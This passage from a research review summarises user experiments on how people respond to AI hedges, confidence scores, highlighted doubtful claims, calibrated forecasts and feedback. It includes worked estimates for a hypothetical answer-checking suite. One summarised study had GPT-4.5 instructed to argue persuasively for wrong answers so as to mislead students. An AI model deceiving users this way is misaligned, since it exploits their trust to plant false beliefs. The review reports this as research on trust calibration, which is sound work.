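| Reingold and colleagues | Between two models | No, it appeared on every review | Accepted less wrong advice |
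| Tsuchiya and Baba | Among several models | Yes | Followed right and wrong majorities less than unanimous panels |
| Mishra and colleagues | Between two assessments by one model | No, by design | No change |

The results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Tsuchiya and Baba compared split panels with unanimous ones. Mishra and colleagues would also have found less acceptance under disagreement if they had compared only the participants who saw the separate assessments, who accepted 53.3% of wrong advice when the assessments disagreed and 75.0% when they agreed. They could tell that agreement had raised acceptance, and that disagreement had not lowered it, only because they also had a group that did not see the assessments. Tsuchiya and Baba had no matching group that received the same panel's majority advice without the votes, so their results could reflect agreement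 raising acceptance, disagreement lowering it, or both.

The contrast with Lu and colleagues remains, because their study had a control group. A likely reason is that the two studies showed people different kinds of conflict. In Lu and colleagues' study, a second adviser directly contradicted the recommendation, which left one opinion on each side. In the car experiment, one of the two assessments still supported the overall advice when they disagreed, and people may have assumed that the system had already taken the other into account. A test suite can produce both kinds of conflict. "7 of 10 replies agreed" leaves the answer with majority support, as in the car experiment. A failed follow-up that contradicts the tenant's 48-hour figure is more like a second adviser who objects.

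Whether disagreement predicts error matters even more for judging these results. A warning that lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice alike can still be useful if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Lu and colleagues' participants reacted in this way, which looked like a failure to discriminate. The imaginary test suite flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If every flag lowered acceptance by 20 percentage points, whether or not the answer was right, overall acceptance would fall by 12 points for wrong answers (60% of 20) and by only 2 for right ones. Users would discriminate better even though they couldn't tell a true flag from a false alarm.

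The car experiment shows that agreement can persuade people even when it is worthless as evidence, but it does not show that this persuasion is harmful when agreement makes an answer more likely to be right. The experiment closely matches cases where agreement is nearly worthless in practice, as it was for GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, but it is too pessimistic a guide to a suite of checks that catches most errors.

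The experiments provide much less evidence on whether explaining the signal would help, because none of these displays stated how much a disagreement raised the chance of error. People could also learn this from experience, but Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback on which judgements were correct. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people start with high trust in language models and rely on a model less only after learning of its failures. Even then, their reliance on a consistently unhelpful model fell to roughly chance level only if they had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. Chatbot users often never learn which answers were wrong, so they have little opportunity to learn how much a failed check raises the chance of error.

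### Showing results only when a check fails

Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement cannot persuade anyone. They have not tested this. In their experiment, visible agreement led people to accept more advice, both right and wrong, while visible conflict had no effect. Showing only conflicts would therefore have removed both increases without changing anything else. For this reason, they also suggest telling people what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice and explaining why the assessments differ.

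The harm from hiding passed checks depends on how accurate the system is. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 10% are wrong, the imaginary suite leaves 810 right answers and 40 wrong ones unflagged. If a visible pass had the same effect as visible agreement in the car experiment, users would accept about 75 more of the right answers and five more of the wrong ones. Hiding the passes would prevent both. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a drug dose but not of a film's release date.

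These figures are based on the assumptions that people would react to a chatbot's passed checks as they did to the car assessments, and that hiding a pass removes its influence. But users may take the absence of a warning as a pass, a possibility hinted at in the HILL survey. None of the experiments tested this.

A warning shown only when the check fails has the advantage of being rare. In the example, it would appear on 150 of the 1,000 answers, 60 of which are wrong. If it lowered acceptance of those answers by 20 percentage points, users would accept 12 fewer wrong answers and 18 fewer right ones. If the system were wrong only 2% of the time, they would accept about two fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones.

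Whether this loss matters depends on what people do instead of accepting the answer. All the experiments asked for a final decision, and most gave participants no way to look anything up. A tenant who sees a warning could check the city's rules, so after a false alarm she might lose a few minutes but still end up with the right answer. Kim and colleagues' participants came closest to having this option, because some of Theta's answers had links they could click. When they clicked on at least one, they gave the right answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had links but clicked none. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link.

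## Controlled experiments with scores, highlights and worded uncertainty

A test suite may run dozens of checks, but the tenant is likely to see only a number, a coloured word or a phrase such as "I'm not sure". Several experiments have measured how people react to signals like these. In some, the researchers invented the signal or assigned it at random. In others, it came from a model's token probabilities, the confidence the model stated, or people who already knew the truth. None of the experiments calculated the signal from repeated answers, so they show how people respond to such signals but not how well a test suite would work.

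### First-person and impersonal doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how 404 people responded to hedges, or phrases that express doubt. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory, and all could search the internet. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search assistant. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and were right on four questions and wrong on four.

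One of these three groups saw plain answers. For the other two, the researchers picked half of the answers at random and replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. The hedges were either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
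|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People without AI were the most accurate group, partly because they looked things up: 93% said they had based answers on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

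Accuracy is a fairer measure here than in most such experiments because the AI is right exactly half the time, so people can't raise their accuracy by accepting more of its answers indiscriminately.

Kim and colleagues also split the results by whether the AI was right and whether the answer had a hedge. The acceptance rates below follow from their accuracy figures.

| Group | Answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
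|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | All | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person hedges | With a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal hedges | Without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal hedges | With a hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

In both groups, hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, even though the researchers had placed the hedges at random. This is probably because the hedges made people check. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. People who look up a hedged answer will usually reject it only if it is wrong, so even a randomly placed hedge can help when they are able to find the correct answer. The split between right and wrong answers was exploratory,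 and the figures are estimates from a statistical model.

The same table shows no sign that hedging some answers made people less careful with the rest, as if an answer without a warning had passed a test. People in the hedge groups accepted 56% and 67% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, no more than the 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. The comparison is rough because the estimates come from separate analyses. One participant did write that when the AI seemed confident, they assumed it was correct most of the time.

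First-person hedges may also have made people doubt answers that had no hedge, while the doubt raised by impersonal hedges seems to have been limited to the hedged answers. People who saw first-person hedges accepted fewer wrong answers even when there was no hedge, and they were less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges). They were also more likely to blame the uncertainty on the system's limits, whereas people who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information.

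### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, adapted this design to compare scores at different levels of detail. They gave 192 people in the United States, most of them with a university degree, eight yes-or-no medical questions and answers written by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Again, half of the answers were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could open its links or use a Google search panel beside it. The four groups of 48 people differed only in the uncertainty display:

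- The first group saw no uncertainty information.
- The second saw a bar with one percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated when prompted.
- The third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it. Each part had a percentage that the model had stated and the researchers had then adjusted.
- The fourth saw the words of the answer shaded in red according to the model's token probabilities.

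For the shading, the software calculated

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

so if the model gave "48" a probability of 70%, the word would show 30% uncertainty. The researchers checked that the three displays did not obviously contradict one another. They did not select answers for which the scores were good, because they wanted to keep the overconfidence that is typical of such scores.

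| Display | Accepted overall | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

The marks on words made people accept about six percentage points more of both the right and the wrong answers, so the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed. Accuracy hardly changed either. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the same change in behaviour would have raised accuracy by nearly five points without making people any better at spotting errors. The researchers suggest that the marks offered local reassurance. Perhaps a reader who sees a few red words concludes that the rest of the text is sound. Participants were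 divided on the marks, and some found them distracting.

The gap was smallest with a single score for the whole answer, but differences between the four gaps were not statistically significant, so this may be due to chance.

Scores for steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw them checked less. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Twelve of the 48 never checked anything. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people used the diagram as a substitute for looking outside the system. The size of the fall in link-clicking is uncertain, because a separate analysis in the paper gives 11.8% for right answers and 20.4% for wrong ones, which can't average 31.8%. A test suite carries a similar danger, because a tenant who sees a neat list of eight tests may feel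 that somebody has already done the checking.

The remaining searches were better targeted. People who saw scores for steps searched on 15.7% of questions when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. Those who saw a score for the whole answer also reported searching more often when the AI was wrong. The other two groups showed no significant difference of this kind. The model's stated confidence therefore seems to have led people to check some of the wrong answers. It did not make them more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search. One participant who reported checking carefully got only half of the questions right.

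The displays differed in the source of the scores, the graphics and the level of detail, so it is hard to tell which feature caused which effect. Many participants here were already checking without a prompt, and the interface put the links and the search panel in plain view, which probably explains the contrast with the hedging experiment. A warning could increase checking less than it did among people who rarely searched.

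### Highlighting doubtful claims or hiding them

Do and colleagues tested their six designs for marking doubtful text on two groups of 104 IBM employees. The first experiment used the handmade scores. In the second, software scored each word or phrase by its similarity to a text known to be correct. Both sets of scores depended on having the correct answer, which a deployed chatbot doesn't have.

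About half of the first answer, on Beyoncé's films, was wrong, yet all six designs raised trust in the system, from 2.6 on a seven-point scale to between 3.2 and 3.6. In the second experiment, five of the six did. Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase. Numbers attached to single terms did worst, and in the second experiment participants rated answers with these numbers harder to check than unmarked ones (3.6 against 4.8).

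In an exploratory analysis, people who had already noticed errors trusted the system more after seeing the marks, while the few who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less. This looks like appropriate adjustment, but some of the change could be the usual drift of extreme first ratings towards the middle. Participants gave only ratings, so the experiments don't show whether the marks would have led anyone to accept fewer false claims.

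Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, also measured behaviour. They had 148 IBM employees read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong according to human fact-checkers. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the Wikipedia article before deciding. Each participant saw one of five versions.

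| Version | Statements judged correctly | Opened the article | Trust in the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Right facts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Wrong facts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People judged significantly more statements correctly when the wrong facts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Neither change was significantly better than leaving the text unmarked. The highlights did not help, even though they matched the fact-checkers' labels exactly. Fewer people in the highlight group opened the article, which might explain the result, but the differences in clicking were not significant.

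Hiding did well partly because the labels were so accurate. The average biography had 34 facts, about 15 of them wrong. The imaginary test suite from earlier, which flags 60% of wrong claims and 10% of right ones, would remove about nine wrong facts and two right ones. About six of the remaining 23 facts would still be wrong, and nothing would mark them. If readers reacted to this partly cleaned text as they did to the fully cleaned text, they would also trust the system more. Do and Geyer did not test faulty labels but suggest doing so in later research.

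When a correct claim is wrongly flagged, making it vaguer loses less information than deleting it. In one experiment's example, "moving to Paris in 1950" becomes moving to another country in the 1950s, which is still useful if the original was right. Some users of RELIC, the interface for comparing several replies, also made claims vaguer by hand. But in that experiment the researchers corrected the vague versions themselves, so it does not show how well a model would do this alone.

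### Whether better-calibrated numbers change decisions

A developer with enough graded answers can turn raw agreement into a calibrated percentage. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether this kind of calibration changes what people do. The predictions in the study came from neural networks that forecast rain or loan repayment, not from language models.

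In the rain experiment, 150 people rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast. In the loan experiment, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibration cut the average error in the displayed percentages from about 9 points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans.

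People's decisions followed the calibrated predictions about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust ratings did not differ either. One reason may be that calibration changes the numbers but hardly changes their order. If a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 60% becomes 55%, a person who cancels on the riskier days will still cancel on mostly the same days.

A second correction did have an effect. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people deal with risk, holds that they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common formula for the probability that people act on is

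w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability. With γ = 0.71, the value that Nizri and colleagues took from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers approximately reversed the formula, so that the system displayed more extreme numbers than it had calculated. When they applied this to calibrated predictions, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, in both experiments.

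The study measured only whether people followed predictions more closely, not whether they made better decisions. The method also suits a test suite poorly. A percentage can be adjusted without the reader noticing, but changing a count such as "8 of 10 replies agreed" to "9 of 10" would make it false.

### Showing a model's limitations in advance

A warning can also come before anyone uses the system. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of warning with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. Each person rated 15 of the AI's predictions, which came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the result.

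Before the task, participants saw one of five introductions. Four contained either no examples, good examples, bad examples or one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output, although the skin was the same. This is a failed metamorphic relation, the closest that any display in these experiments comes to the result of a consistency check. However, it was a general caution and included no such check on the 15 cases participants then judged.

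People who saw the warning scored higher on questions about the system's limits, but the warning had a modest effect on their trust. Their ratings of individual predictions differed significantly from those of people who had seen no examples, but mostly not from those of the other groups. On a general trust questionnaire, the differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

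Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases explained roughly ten times as much of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's actual performance than the introduction did. But this is partly because the gap is calculated from the AI's performance, which also differed between sets. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introduction about another 5%.

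Participants' trust did not become better matched to performance over the 15 cases. They never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from.

### Learning from a betting game

People can learn quickly if they find out whether an AI's answers were right. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, built a game around 60 questions with fictional premises, so that nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, players saw an AI's answer and a confidence score, both simulated by the researchers. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then found out whether the AI was right.

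On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so only scores from 45% to 55% were ambiguous. This gives an AUROC of about 0.96, far above the 0.75 or so that repeated sampling often reaches on benchmarks. A player who accepted every answer above 45% would judge about 91% of them correctly, the most the scores allow. Players who saw only normal questions judged 89% correctly, so with immediate feedback they made almost full use of a very good signal.

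A second group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence of at least 70%, then 45 more normal questions. Afterwards they bet an average of 5 cents instead of 7, and 78% of their judgements were correct. A third group saw five right answers with confidence of 40% or less, which did less damage. After those five answers, players earned 4.0 cents per question in the second group and 4.2 in the third, compared with 5.2 for players who saw only normal questions.

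The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet soon after | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements soon after | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

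After five such answers, players eventually judged almost as well as the undisturbed group, but their trust did not recover and they kept betting less. In another version, confidently wrong answers about mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, and confidently wrong answers about trivia lowered bets on mathematics.

A self-consistent error looks much like one of these disturbances, because the tenant sees "10 of 10 replies agreed" and later learns that the answer was wrong. But a reasonably accurate chatbot would very rarely make five such errors in a row, and the drop in bets after a single disturbance was small and not statistically clear. Chatbot users may also go days between questions, and Dhuliawala and colleagues expect such gaps to weaken the reaction.

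### Feedback without a signal for each answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows the effect of feedback when nothing on the screen distinguishes one answer from another. In its first experiment, 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. On the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. For the fifth, the researchers chose a question on which the student had been unsure, and the model always argued against the student's answer.

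The model persuaded 95% of students after four right answers, 80% after a mixed record and 61% after four wrong ones. But students were no better at resisting false claims than true ones. On the last question, the model persuaded them 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% when it argued for a true one, a difference that was not significant. Students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

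The feedback taught participants how far to trust the model in general, but did not help them judge a particular answer. They learned even this only by being told which answers were correct. Overall, people who received feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

The students noticed the errors and rated the always-wrong model as saying incorrect things much more often than the always-right one. They were less able to tell whether the always-wrong model had made honest mistakes or was following instructions to mislead them.

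### What makes a signal improve discrimination

By itself, a general warning, an introduction or a poor track record can only move acceptance up or down. A signal on individual answers can widen the gap by appearing more often on wrong answers, by prompting people to check, or both:

change in the gap = recall × (fall in acceptance of flagged wrong answers) − false-alarm rate × (fall in acceptance of flagged right answers)

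In the hedging experiment, an impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.2 points and of right answers by 11.7. The researchers hedged half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, so the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers widened by 0.5 × 15.2 − 0.5 × 11.7, or about 2 points. If the imaginary suite had placed the same hedges, on 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the gap would have widened by 0.6 × 15.2 − 0.1 × 11.7, or about 8 points. With first-person hedges, the suite's placement would have widened it by about 5 points instead of 3.

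These estimates assume that people would react to a suite's warnings as they did to random ones. They also suggest that the wording with the clearest overall effect may not be the best choice for a suite. First-person hedges seem to have made people doubt the whole system, which is sensible when half of its answers are wrong. When a warning is informative, it is more useful for people to doubt only the flagged answer.

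How people should respond to a flag also depends on how reliably it indicates an error. In the betting game, an answer with very low confidence was certain to be wrong, so players could reject it on that basis alone. The imaginary suite's flags are much less reliable. When the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, 60% of the flagged answers are correct, so someone who can't look anything up and only wants to be right as often as possible should accept even flagged answers.

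Such a flag helps when it leads users to check the answer. If users looked up all 150 flagged answers in every 1,000 and always found the truth, they would catch 60 errors and leave 40. If they looked up only 34% of them, the share of hedged answers for which people in the first-person group reported relying on their own search, they would catch about 20 errors and leave 80. If the display discouraged checking, as the scores for reasoning steps seem to have done, users would catch even fewer errors, no matter how accurate the flags were.
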